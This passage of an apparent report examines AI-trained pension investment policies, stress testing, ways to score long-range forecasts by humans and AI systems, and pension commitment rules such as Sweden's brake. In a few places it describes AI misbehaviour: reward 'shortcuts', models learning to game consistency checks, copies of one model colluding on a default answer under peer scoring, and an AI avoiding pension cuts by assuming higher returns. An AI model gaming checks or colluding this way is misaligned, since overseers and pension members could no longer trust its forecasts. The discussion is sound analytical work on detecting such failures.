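CPB's *A financial market model for the Netherlands* (2015) describes a model in which share returns, bond returns, interest rates and inflation depend on observed factors and two hidden ones, which analysts infer from the data. Instead of using equations, a block bootstrap joins stretches of consecutive months or years from real history. This keeps long crises intact, but it can't produce a kind of crisis that has never happened.

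Running more scenarios does not make the model's constants more accurate. Ten thousand scenarios with an average return of 4% cannot show whether the average should have been 3%. This seems to matter in practice in the Netherlands, where the central bank publishes a new scenario set every quarter. *Changes to the Uniform Scenario Set*, a paper from the pensions research network Netspar, lists investment policy, members' pension estimates and decisions about the transition to individual accounts among the set's uses. It finds that economic developments often explain only part of the change from one set to the next. The rest comes from uncertainty about the model and its constants, and pension projections can vary widely as a result. The paper warns against treating the results as absolute truth and discusses, among other remedies, publishing several versions based on different assumptions.

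### Training a pension policy in a simulator

Inside a simulator, the missing training signal is no longer missing, because the developer can see how a whole career turns out. Armstrong, Buescu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-learning a family of solutions to an optimal pension investment problem*, trained a neural network this way at King's College London. Their simulated market has one risky asset, whose yearly returns are independent with a fixed average and volatility, and one safe asset that pays constant interest. Training repeats these steps:

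1. The simulator draws random market shocks for a member's whole life.
2. Each year, the network sees the shocks so far and chooses how much to hold in the risky asset. After retirement, it also chooses how much of the pot to pay out.
3. The simulator updates the pot. Survivors also share the money of members who have died.
4. At the end, a formula scores the member's retirement income.
5. The program calculates how small changes to the network would have altered the average score over many lives, then adjusts the network to raise it.

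The researchers wanted one network to serve people with different preferences, such as how much risk they would accept and what income they considered adequate. Simply adding these preferences as inputs failed because a few combinations produced far larger adjustments to the network than the others and dominated the training. They fixed this by dividing each score by an estimate of how much scores vary for people with those preferences. This scaling does not change which policy is best for anyone.

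Armstrong and colleagues used a simple market partly so that they could check the networks' answers against a slower mathematical method known to converge on the right one. They could do this for networks trained on one set of preferences at a time. Over 100 combinations, the average error was 0.70%. This low error confirms only that the network can find nearly the best policy for the simulated market.

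An earlier study shows how much a trained policy depends on its reward. Ozhamaratli and Barucca (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Investment and Saving Strategy Selection*, trained a policy on nearly 30,000 simulated workers who divided their income between spending, cash savings and a pension. They used US census data to determine the workers' pay and spells of unemployment, and set the investment returns themselves. The reward included penalties for running out of money, and they report that badly tuned penalties led to "unintended shortcuts". They also fixed retirement income at 80% of earlier pay, which forced the policy to save so much that people had comparatively little to spend while working.

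### Why a policy inherits its simulator's mistakes

A policy trained in a simulator gets all its information about the world from that simulator. Armstrong and colleagues assume, for example, that predictions of how long members in general will live are correct. In a very large fund of identical members, if a share p of them die in a year, each survivor's pot grows by p / (1 − p). With 2% of members dying, that adds 2.04%. If medical progress cuts deaths to 1.5%, it adds only 1.52%, about half a percentage point less. Training did not prepare the policy for this drop, because it never occurred in the simulator.

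The period over which a developer measures risk can change which decision looks best. In *Beyond the Status Quo*, Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2024) calculated the best portfolio for a moderately cautious American investor. When they measured risk month by month, the portfolio held 24% in government bonds. Over 30 years, bonds and short-term government bills together fell to 1%, and foreign shares rose from 50% to 73%. Bonds look safe from month to month, but inflation can erode their value for many years in a row, which a simulator that draws each year independently would miss.

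Like a chatbot trained on simulated hindsight, a policy will also favour whatever its simulator overrates. In a market like the one Armstrong and colleagues simulated, a standard formula for the best share to hold in the risky asset is

extra return over the safe asset / (risk aversion × volatility²).

With an extra return of 4%, a risk aversion of 4 and a volatility of 15%, the optimal share of the portfolio to hold in the risky asset is 44%. If the simulator wrongly uses a volatility of 10%, the share rises to 100%. A toll road's volatility could easily look that low if the road is valued only once a year.

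Chance errors distort a policy here just as they distort the result when a model picks the highest-scoring of many policies. Suppose ten asset classes have the same true average return, and the developer estimates each one from a century of data with 15% annual volatility and independent errors. The asset class with the highest estimate will, on average, appear to return about 2.3 percentage points a year more than it does.

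### A stress protocol

Trustees can't remove every error from a simulator, but they can find out how much a policy depends on those errors. They should freeze the policy and write down what counts as failure before they run any of these tests.

| Test | What to change | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar simulator | Use a generator that other people built on a different principle, such as blocks of history from many countries for a policy trained on equations | Most of the policy's advantage disappears |
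| Lower returns | Take one or two points off each asset class in turn, then off all of them | A small change to one asset ruins the result |
| Longer lives | Reduce death rates by 20% at every age for everyone | Money runs out, or later cohorts pay for earlier ones |
| Missing regimes (long periods unlike any in the training data) | Add a 30-year loss on shares, a closed stock exchange, or a decade in which shares and bonds fall together | The policy keeps raising its bets, or depends on selling something nobody will buy |
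| Simple rule | Run a fixed mix of assets through all the tests above | The policy wins only in the simulator that trained it |

Simulations should also combine some of these changes. For the worker who pays in £3,000 a year for forty years, the table shows the yearly income that would use up the pot exactly, assuming it earns 2% after inflation during retirement.

| Yearly return before retirement | Money lasts 20 years | Money lasts 25 years |
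|---|---|---|
| 4% | £17,400 | £14,600 |
| 3% | £13,800 | £11,600 |
| 2% | £11,100 | £9,300 |

A return one percentage point lower cuts the income by about a fifth. Making the money last five years longer cuts it by roughly the same amount, and the two changes together cut it by a third.

Nobody can give a sensible probability to a regime that has never occurred, so the trustees shouldn't average results from such regimes with the rest. They should look at each result separately, including how it affects different cohorts, and decide whether they could accept it.

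Trustees should treat the simple rule as a serious alternative to a complicated AI policy. In the 2024 study, Anarkulova and colleagues compared a fixed mix of one-third domestic and two-thirds foreign shares with a typical target-date fund, which moves from shares to bonds as people age. Under a common rule for retirement spending, a couple had a 7.0% chance of running out of money with the fixed mix and 19.7% with the target-date fund. The comparison favored the fixed mix, because the researchers had chosen it to do well in the same simulator. Still, if an AI policy can't clearly beat a simple rule, trustees should use the rule, because they can understand it and explain it to members.

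If developers adjust the policy after each failure, these tests become part of its training, so someone outside the development team should hold back one simulator and use it only once, to test the final version.

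## Scoring forecasts whose answers are decades away

Every simulator contains forecasts of returns, inflation and how long people will live, and the quality of a binding decision depends on those forecasts. The usual way to judge a forecaster is to wait and see what happens. For outcomes in 2066, trustees can instead look at how well people and AI systems have forecast over shorter periods, and use methods that score a forecast before anyone knows the answer. These methods can catch careless or muddled forecasters, but they mostly miss errors that all the forecasters share.

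### The Brier score and calibration

The Brier score, used above to show the effect of leakage, is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. To score a forecast of a quantity, the tester asks a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether the fund's average return to 2066 will exceed 3%.

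Forecasters get their best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance, reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, while reporting 50% gives 0.25 and reporting 0% gives 0.30.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Suppose inflation exceeds 4% in two of the next ten years, and three people forecast each year in advance.

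| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average Brier score | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% every year | 0.16 | Yes |
| B | 50% in four years, including both high-inflation years, and 0% in the other six | 0.10 | Yes |
| C | 90% in the two high-inflation years and 30% in the other eight | 0.074 | No |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish one year from another. C is badly calibrated, since the events given a 30% chance never happened, but distinguishes the years so well that C has the best score of the three. Trustees should therefore ask for measures of both calibration and the ability to distinguish years, and for far more than ten forecasts.

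### How accuracy changes over 25 years

Very few people have recorded long-range forecasts carefully enough for anyone to score them. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) uses questions that Philip Tetlock put to 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged which countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged which borders would change.

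A follow-up by the same researchers, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measured how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Topic and forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, specialists and others | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |

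Specialists had an advantage in forecasts about nuclear weapons but not in forecasts about borders. Tetlock and colleagues favour the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that nuclear programmes have a few well-understood requirements, while borders change for many local reasons. By that reasoning, expertise should help more with forecasts of life expectancy than of share prices, because investors trade on any pattern they notice and so tend to remove it.

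The results are encouraging but fragile. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and the forecasters worked in a hurry. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. There were also few events to predict. The five nuclear "successes" in the 25-year data come from only three countries, because two of those countries appeared in both surveys.

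A larger tournament has so far produced only short-range results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022. On the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) were about equally accurate. The official projections for US Social Security provide a longer record for pensions, but they mostly give amounts rather than probabilities.

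Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, studied old long-range forecasts and found that they were often worded too imprecisely to score. Official statistics can also change or disappear before a forecast can be scored. For example, the method for calculating Britain's Retail Prices Index is due to change in 2030. Anyone recording a forecast for 2066 should name the index it refers to and specify a replacement in case that index ends.

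### AI systems and superforecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on short-range questions. The main evidence comes from *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public test that releases 1,000 questions every two weeks. All the questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so models can't have seen the answers in training, as they can in backtests. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In the first round, in July 2024, superforecasters still clearly beat every language model.

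Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and p-values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values are too high to establish a difference in accuracy, but they don't prove that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate.

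The human forecasts all date from 2024, and the institute warns that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time. Questions from data series cover dates from 7 days to 10 years ahead, but the longest forecasts anyone can score before July 2027 are for one year ahead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the finding a week later in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally rely on teamwork and updating. It also pointed out that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its concern about models copying market prices turned out to be well founded.

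*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) recalculated the market scores of 527 entries. It found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had been given, and that none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters, who had also seen the price, and Cassi came closest to beating it. When the benchmark's own basic models were not given the price, they scored 51.5 on an index where answering 50% every time scores 50. This matters for pensions because a model forecasting a retirement income in 2066 has no market price to copy.

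A newer comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), uses up-to-date human forecasts. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be significant. A year earlier the gap was about 20 points. These horizons are also short. Metaculus, which runs the contest, used 297 questions in the spring round, and all of them resolved between January and May. The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

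### Forecasting what a decision will cause

Trustees need to know what will happen if they choose a particular portfolio, which is harder to forecast than what will happen whatever they choose. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI systems match top forecasters on ordinary questions but reports that they did significantly worse on "if" questions in a test about a year earlier. Specialists he spoke to thought AI systems were still behind superforecasters on these. He also says that both people and AI systems keep underestimating AI progress, which could affect wages and returns for most of the worker's career.

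Even an accurate answer to an "if" question can mislead. Suppose pension schemes usually move into bonds when their employer is in trouble. A forecaster could correctly predict lower pensions in schemes that hold more bonds, even if bonds make pensions safer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, avoid this problem by asking forecasters to suppose that someone adopts the policy immediately and that everything else stays the same at first. Nobody can observe what happens both with and without the policy, so even in 2066 these forecasts will have no certain answer.

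### Checking whether forecasts fit together

Evaluators can catch contradictions between forecasts long before any of the answers are known. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that inflation will average above 4%, and a 50% chance of a low pension if it does. The chance of both must then be 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5%. If the forecaster instead gives 20%, at least one of the three forecasts is wrong.

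A trader could make a certain profit from this mistake if the forecaster agreed to bet at those odds:

1. Sell the forecaster, for 20p, a ticket that pays £1 if inflation is high and the pension is low.
2. Buy, for 50p, a ticket that pays £1 if the pension is low. If inflation turns out not to be high, the forecaster refunds the 50p.
3. Buy, for 12.5p, a ticket that pays 50p if inflation is high.

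The trader ends up 7.5p ahead whatever happens, which is exactly the gap between 20% and 12.5%.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured how badly forecasts contradict each other, using the guaranteed profit under a slightly different betting rule. They ran ten kinds of check on a range of language models and compared the results with the models' Brier scores on questions that resolved in mid-2024. A positive correlation below means that models with worse contradictions also tended to forecast worse.

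| Check | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| The rule in the inflation example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The forecast equals the average of the forecasts given each possible piece of news | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The inflation rule did very well, but the test covered only a few models and questions that resolved within months. Models that do well on one task also tend to do well on others. Error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38.

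The researchers then tried to improve a model's forecasts by making them consistent. Without retraining the model, they wrote a program that asked it related questions and adjusted the answers until a trader could no longer profit. This reduced the kinds of contradiction the program targeted, but did not reliably reduce other kinds or make the forecasts more accurate.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of high inflation at 25%, the chance of a low pension given high inflation at 50%, and the chance of both at 20%. These forecasts are inconsistent, because 25% × 50% is 12.5%. The forecaster could fix this by lowering the 20% to 12.5%, raising the chance of high inflation to 40%, or raising the chance of a low pension given high inflation to 80%. The arithmetic doesn't show which number was wrong. Training a model on consistency checks like this would probably make the problem worse, because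 the model could learn to give whatever answers pass. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to everything passes several checks, though it fails this one because 50% × 50% is 25%. They suggest having an opponent invent new checks that the model is likely to fail.

Evaluators can also check whether a long-range forecast correctly accounts for how risk accumulates. If an employer has a 2% chance of failing each year, independently of other years, its chance of failing within forty years is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%. People who add up the yearly risks get 80%, and people who forget that risk accumulates give an answer close to 2%.

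A forecast can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. Probabilities found by counting the scenarios in a simulator are always consistent with one another, even if the simulator's average return is a percentage point too high. Running the checks on more copies of the same model won't reveal that error. Consistency checks are therefore better for rejecting forecasters than for choosing among those who pass.

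### Whether changes of mind are the right size

Evaluators can also learn something from how forecasts change between 2026 and 2030. Today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts one expects to make later, so a forecaster who expects to raise the figure next year should raise it now.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin built a test on this principle. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast. This is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. They measure movement as the sum of the squared revisions. For a rational forecaster, movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty.

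Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a low pension. Next year's news has a two-thirds chance of being good, which would lower the forecast to 20%, and a one-third chance of being bad, which would raise it to 50%. The expected squared movement is ⅔ × 0.1² + ⅓ × 0.2² = 0.02. Uncertainty starts at 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and will fall on average to ⅔ × 0.16 + ⅓ × 0.25 = 0.19, which is also a drop of 0.02.

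Two invented records show what the test can catch.

| Record | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten revisions back and forth between 30% and 50% | 0.40 | 0 | The forecaster overreacts to news |
| Eight revisions of five points each, from 50% down to 10% | 0.02 | 0.16 | The forecaster reacts too slowly |

One record proves little, because a rational forecaster can be unlucky, so the scheme needs many forecasts on fairly unrelated questions. It should also continue the same record when it replaces its model. If each new version changes the forecast without any new information about the world, the movement adds up and the test will detect it.

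A forecaster who never changes an answer easily passes a test that compares forecast movement with the fall in uncertainty, since both are zero. Forecasters who share a wrong belief about average returns may also pass for years, because little evidence arrives to correct them. A hundred copies of one model will revise their forecasts together, so they supply roughly one track record.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

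Reciprocal scoring scores a forecast against other people's forecasts instead of the missing answer. Karger and colleagues divide good forecasters into two separate groups and reward each person for a forecast close to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and report its best estimate, the best strategy is to do the same.

Forecasters earn the reward for any shared answer, whether or not they researched it. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they all forecast the same average return. They could all research the question and answer 3%, or all repeat the industry's usual 4% without researching it. In both cases, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that the second outcome disappears if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will always do the research, and if everyone who does the research expects to reach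 the same answer.

In the first experiment, people were randomly assigned to different kinds of scoring. Those under reciprocal scoring, who had to predict other forecasters' answers, were about as accurate as people scored on real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group with no reward for accuracy. However, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, points out that the reciprocal scoring group was predicting a separate panel of superforecasters. This setup is easier to trust than one in which two groups only predict each other.

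In the second experiment, two groups of skilled forecasters estimated how 13 US government policies would affect Covid deaths. The groups' estimates converged, and Karger and colleagues argue that the resulting ranking of policies holds up in hindsight. But the scoring rewarded forecasters for converging, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

The method depends on finding good forecasters first. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers with enough money to start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. Organisers could choose AI systems in a similar way, although skill at forecasting nine months ahead may not carry over to forecasting forty years ahead.

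Self-resolving markets work in sequence instead. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have forecasters report one after another, with some chance that the market closes after each report. The final forecast then stands in for the truth, and nearly everyone's payment depends on how close they came to it. If the final forecast is q, a forecaster who reported p scores

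q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p).

If the last forecaster reports 30%, an earlier forecaster who reported 30% scores −0.61, which is better than the −0.76 for reporting 10%. This rewards honest reporting because later forecasters have more information and nobody knows in advance who will be last. A 2024 review found little evidence on how well markets scored this way work in practice. A group can also manipulate the scores by agreeing on a number beforehand, because the last member's report determines how everyone else is scored.

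### Scoring against later forecasters

Interim scoring compares a forecast with what a crowd believes some years later. *ForecastBench* does this for market questions that are still open, using the squared difference between the forecast and the previous day's crowd forecast. Karger and colleagues justify this by arguing that crowd forecasts tend to move closer to the truth as a question's resolution date approaches.

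Suppose that in 2026 a model gives a 20% chance that returns to 2066 will average below 2%, and that by 2031 a crowd gives 35%. The model's interim score is the squared difference, (0.20 − 0.35)² = 0.0225. If 35% is the right probability given what people know in 2031, the model's expected final Brier score is 0.0225 + 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.25. The added term, 0.2275, is the same for every forecaster, so on average the interim score ranks them correctly.

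It is harder to show that the crowd deserves that trust. In Dominus's data on 3,175 resolved questions, market prices had an average Brier score of 0.084, and prices ten days later scored 0.077 (lower is better). The later crowds were somewhat more accurate, but they were forecasting events in the near future. Five years of returns with 15% annual volatility still leave a standard error of 6.7 percentage points on the average annual return, so the crowd of 2031 will know little more about the long-run return than the crowd of 2026 did.

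Interim scoring also rewards forecasters for predicting which views will be popular. Forecasters who expect everyone to be optimistic in 2031 can expect an optimistic forecast made in 2026 to score well. The later crowd may even have learned its view from the forecasts it is judging, particularly if it consists of AI systems trained on published forecasts. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), a proposal for a worldwide forecasting system, would label all such scores provisional and keep them separate from scores based on facts.

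### When the forecasters are copies of one model

Peer-based methods all assume that different forecasters know different things. Karger and colleagues worry that someone who finds an obscure but important article will ignore it because the other group won't have read it. They propose using large groups. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Fifty copies of one model that search in the same way will probably all find it or all miss it, so the chance that they all miss it stays close to 90%.

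Copies can also collude without communicating. Each can predict the others' answers from its own, so they can all give an easy default such as 4% and earn the reward every time.

Agreement among forecasters is misleading when they share errors. Suppose two panels of 50 forecasters estimate the long-run return, and each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of one percentage point. The table compares a panel whose members' errors are independent with one whose members share 80% of their error variance.

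| | Typical gap between the panels | Typical error of each panel |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.20 points | 0.14 points |
| Mostly shared errors | 0.09 points | 0.90 points |

The panels with shared errors agree more closely and are about six times as wrong. Reciprocal scoring would pay them more.

Adding models from other developers helps only if they make different mistakes and forecast reasonably well. In the summer contest that Wilson reports, the ten best AI systems almost matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 systems finished 12 points behind.

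Before relying on agreement between two panels of forecasters, the people running a scheme can estimate how much error the panels share. They would give both panels a few hundred varied questions that resolve within a year, then check whether the panels tend to be too high on the same questions. If so, they should count the two panels as little more than one opinion about 2066. Finding that the panels make different mistakes is only partly reassuring, because they may still share an assumption about the next forty years.

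## Deciding how firmly to bind the future

Trustees should expect to discover after 2026 that some of their decisions were mistakes, however well they test a system and its forecasts. They can prepare by keeping decisions revisable. But members need some decisions to stay fixed, because few people will save for forty years on terms that may change at any time.

### What waiting is worth

Quasi-option value is the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. According to the OECD, it applies when results are uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

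Suppose a pension fund is considering a twenty-year contract that has a 60% chance of gaining £10 million and a 40% chance of losing £10 million. Waiting a year costs £1 million but reveals whether the contract would gain or lose money.

- Locking in now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = £2 million on average.
- Waiting, then locking in only if the news is good, is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = £5 million.

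The information saves the fund from a £10 million loss in 40% of cases, so it is worth £4 million, which is the quasi-option value. Subtracting the cost of waiting leaves £3 million, which corresponds to the "option value" used in finance. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains how the two are related.

An AI system that ignores later learning assumes that the fund will know no more next year than it does now. It values waiting at 2 − 1 = £1 million, so it locks in. If p is the probability of the good case, such a system locks in whenever 20p − 10 is above zero, that is, when p is above 0.5. Once later learning is included, locking in beats waiting only if 20p − 10 is greater than 10p − 1, that is, when p is above 0.9. The system therefore commits too early when p is between 0.5 and 0.9.

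A developer can train a policy to undervalue delay without noticing. If every simulated future has the same average return, the policy has nothing to learn by waiting, so delay seems to have only drawbacks. The developer should draw a new average for each simulated future and make the policy infer it from the returns.

Waiting is worth less if the news is unreliable. If the news is right with probability a, whichever case holds, waiting is worth 10a − 5, so it beats locking in only if a is above 0.7. Investment returns are rarely that reliable. Even with a good comparison fund, ten years of returns would distinguish a true average of 3% from one of 4% only about 70% of the time, and waiting ten years would cost far more than waiting one. By contrast, trustees may learn within months whether a toll road will get planning permission. Before delaying, they should name the fact they expect to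 learn and the date by which they expect to learn it.

Trustees can also commit to part of a contract. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that some conclusions about option value need modifying when commitment can be partial. In the example, committing to half the contract now and deciding on the rest in a year is worth £3.5 million, less than waiting. But if the first half were much more profitable than the second, a partial commitment could be the best choice.

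### Why a promise has to hold

The economic case for commitment comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which showed that the best plan today may be one that later decision-makers will want to abandon, a problem known as time inconsistency. One of its examples is a government that tries to stop people building on a flood plain by announcing that it won't pay for flood defences there. If people build anyway, protecting their houses becomes the best policy, and people who foresee this build from the start.

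In *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, Stokey (2003) emphasises that the problem arises even in a society of identical households. It can arise even when the decision-makers are neither greedy nor incompetent.

Suppose a pension scheme promises a worker £10,000 a year from 2066, but later trustees can rewrite the promise. In 2026, the best plan includes keeping the promise, because the worker will save only if she trusts it. By 2056 she has paid in for thirty years, and cutting her pension can't undo those contributions. An AI system that recalculates the best policy that year may find that the money would do more good elsewhere. But younger workers will see the cut and save less, so a system that treats each year separately can do badly even by its own objective.

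The worker will also discount the promise in advance. If a new board takes over every five years and each has a 10% chance of halving her pension, the chance that none of the eight boards cuts it is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Even if the pension can be halved only once, the promised £10,000 is worth about £7,150 on average.

Quasi-option value, which favors flexibility, and time inconsistency, which favors commitment, usually apply to different parts of a decision. Trustees benefit from being free to change the investments when they learn something about the world, but they lose members' trust if they use that freedom to change who gets paid. The AI system should therefore be able to revise the portfolio but not the promise to members. The scheme also needs a rule for what happens when the fund can't afford the promise.

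### Whether the living may bind their successors

Even a promise that everyone wants today will bind people who never agreed to it. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to do this, since "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". (Usufruct is the right to use property and take its produce without using it up.) He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that no public debt, law or constitution should bind people for longer than that.

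According to the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, James Madison replied that the dead also leave improvements, and that the living who benefit from them owe a debt in return. He also warned that if laws expired regularly, property would lose value because nobody could rely on the rules that protected it. He thought that people tacitly accept a law when they could repeal it but don't.

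Jefferson's rule would make most pensions impossible, because a promise made to a 25-year-old in 2026 would expire in 2045, when that person was 44. Madison's argument suits pensions better and limits what trustees may do. People who join in 2055 can fairly inherit obligations if they also inherit assets to pay for them, but an unfunded promise leaves them only the debt. Madison's argument from tacit consent is weaker here, since new members can't repeal a promise that the law protects.

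In March 2021 Germany's highest court ruled on a similar question about a climate law that set emission limits up to 2030. Krämer-Hoppe (2021) explains in *The Climate Protection Order of the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany* that the emissions allowed by then would nearly exhaust the country's remaining carbon budget. People would afterwards have to cut emissions so sharply that they would lose much of their freedom in daily life. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the law violated fundamental rights because it did not specify reductions from 2031 in enough detail. The legislature had until the end of 2022 to amend it.

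The court based this "intertemporal" protection on the future freedom of the complainants themselves, some of whom were minors. The protection therefore helps a 25-year-old more directly than someone born in 2030. Legal scholars also dispute the court's reasoning, and *Intertemporaler Schutz grundrechtlicher Freiheit* (Behrendt, 2024) finds weaknesses in its concept.

Pension trustees could borrow the order's method, although it does not govern pension schemes. They would ask how many of the limited choices available a decision uses up, and who will have to manage with the rest. If the trustees of 2026 commit 80% of a fund for twenty years, the trustees of 2036 can redirect only the other 20%. The court required the legislature to plan for the years after 2030, but did not forbid it to bind the future. Trustees could likewise require a plan for later years before approving any long commitment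 that an AI system proposes.

### Sweden's automatic balancing mechanism

A rule that adjusts by formula is a middle course between a fixed promise and one that trustees can rewrite. Sweden's public earnings-related pension is the best-documented example. Workers pay in 16% of their earnings, which mostly goes straight to current pensioners, and the state records each worker's contributions in an account. Settergren (2019), in *Reasons, design and performance of the Swedish automatic balance mechanism*, and Barr and Diamond (2011), in *Improving Sweden’s Automatic Pension Adjustment Mechanism*, describe how it originally worked:

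1. Each year, officials add up what the system owes. This is the total of workers' accounts, plus current pensions multiplied by the number of years pensioners can expect to receive them.
2. They value future contributions by multiplying a year's contributions by the average time between paying money in and drawing it out. If the average krona comes in from someone aged 42 and goes out to someone aged 72, they multiply by 30.
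3. They add the buffer fund and divide the total by what the system owes. The result is the balance ratio.
4. If the ratio is at least 1, accounts grow in line with average earnings. Pensions in payment grow about 1.6 percentage points more slowly, because the starting pension already includes an advance on that growth.
5. If the ratio is below 1, the "brake" multiplies the growth factor by it. With earnings growth of 3.6% and a ratio of 0.99, pensions rise by 1.036 × 0.99 / 1.016 − 1, or 0.95%, instead of 1.97%.
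6. When the ratio recovers, accounts and pensions grow faster until they are back on the path that earnings would have set.

The ratio first fell below 1 in 2008, and the brake was due to operate in 2010. Barr and Diamond report that the original rule would have cut pensions by about 4.6% that year, so the government softened the formula before its first use. They point out that adjusting more slowly at the start means adjusting more later. Figures from Pensionsmyndigheten, the Swedish pensions agency, show a larger cut in 2011 than in 2010.

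| Year | Change in pensions | Approximate effect of the brake |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | −3.0% | −1.7 points |
| 2011 | −4.3% | −4.5 points |
| 2014 | −2.7% | −1.6 points |

By 2011, the brake had left pensions 6.2% lower than they would otherwise have been, according to Lowen's *Balanseringens inverkan på pensionerna samt hushållens inkomster totalt* (2013). Even if pensions later catch up fully, pensioners aren't repaid for the years when they were lower, and Barr and Diamond calculate that workers can end up slightly better off than if the brake had never operated.

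The cuts became a major issue in the 2010 election, and politicians responded by lowering pensioners' taxes. Settergren says tax cuts reduced or cancelled the loss in all three years when pensions fell. The formula therefore protected the pension system's finances, but taxpayers paid part of the cost. In 2015 the government proposed limiting the brake to a third of any deficit in a single year, and parliament adopted the change.

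An earlier decision had also made the brake more likely to operate. Between 1999 and 2001, the state moved 258 billion kronor, about a third of the buffer fund, into its own budget. Regeringen's *Utdelning av överskott i inkomstpensionssystemet* (2026), a government bill, concludes that in hindsight the transfers were too large, because they helped trigger the brake and prolong its effects. Pensioners had lower incomes from 2010 to 2017.

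The same bill created an "accelerator" to match the brake, in force since August 2026. If the balance ratio exceeds 1.15, a third of the excess is used to raise pensions and account balances that year, so a ratio of 1.18 would add 1%. The ratio for 2026 was 1.1695, but *Pensionen höjs 2027* (Habbe, 2026) reports no extra money for 2027, the first year the rule applies. All eight parties in parliament supported the rule. Jönköping University objected that the brake and the accelerator are asymmetrical, because the system can later reverse a brake but never takes back a payout. Three of the funds that manage the buffer asked for a cap on payouts. The government thought a large payout in any one year was unlikely, and it introduced the rule without a cap but promised to study one.

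Swedish politicians have changed the formula repeatedly, but they had to do it openly, through legislation. A formula can't stop people from changing their minds later, so making them do it openly is probably the most it can achieve.

The designers kept forecasts out of the formula because, Settergren explains, they distrusted "intelligent, forward looking rules". They expected such rules, or the people applying them, to break down under political pressure once pensions had to be cut. An AI system that forecasts returns and adjusts pensions accordingly would be such a rule, and it could avoid every cut by assuming a slightly higher return. Trustees who want the benefits of a formula should base it on recorded data that anyone can check, and use the AI system only to warn them that a cut is coming.

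### Sunset clauses, reviews and caps

Trustees can also limit how long a decision lasts or how much of the fund it covers.

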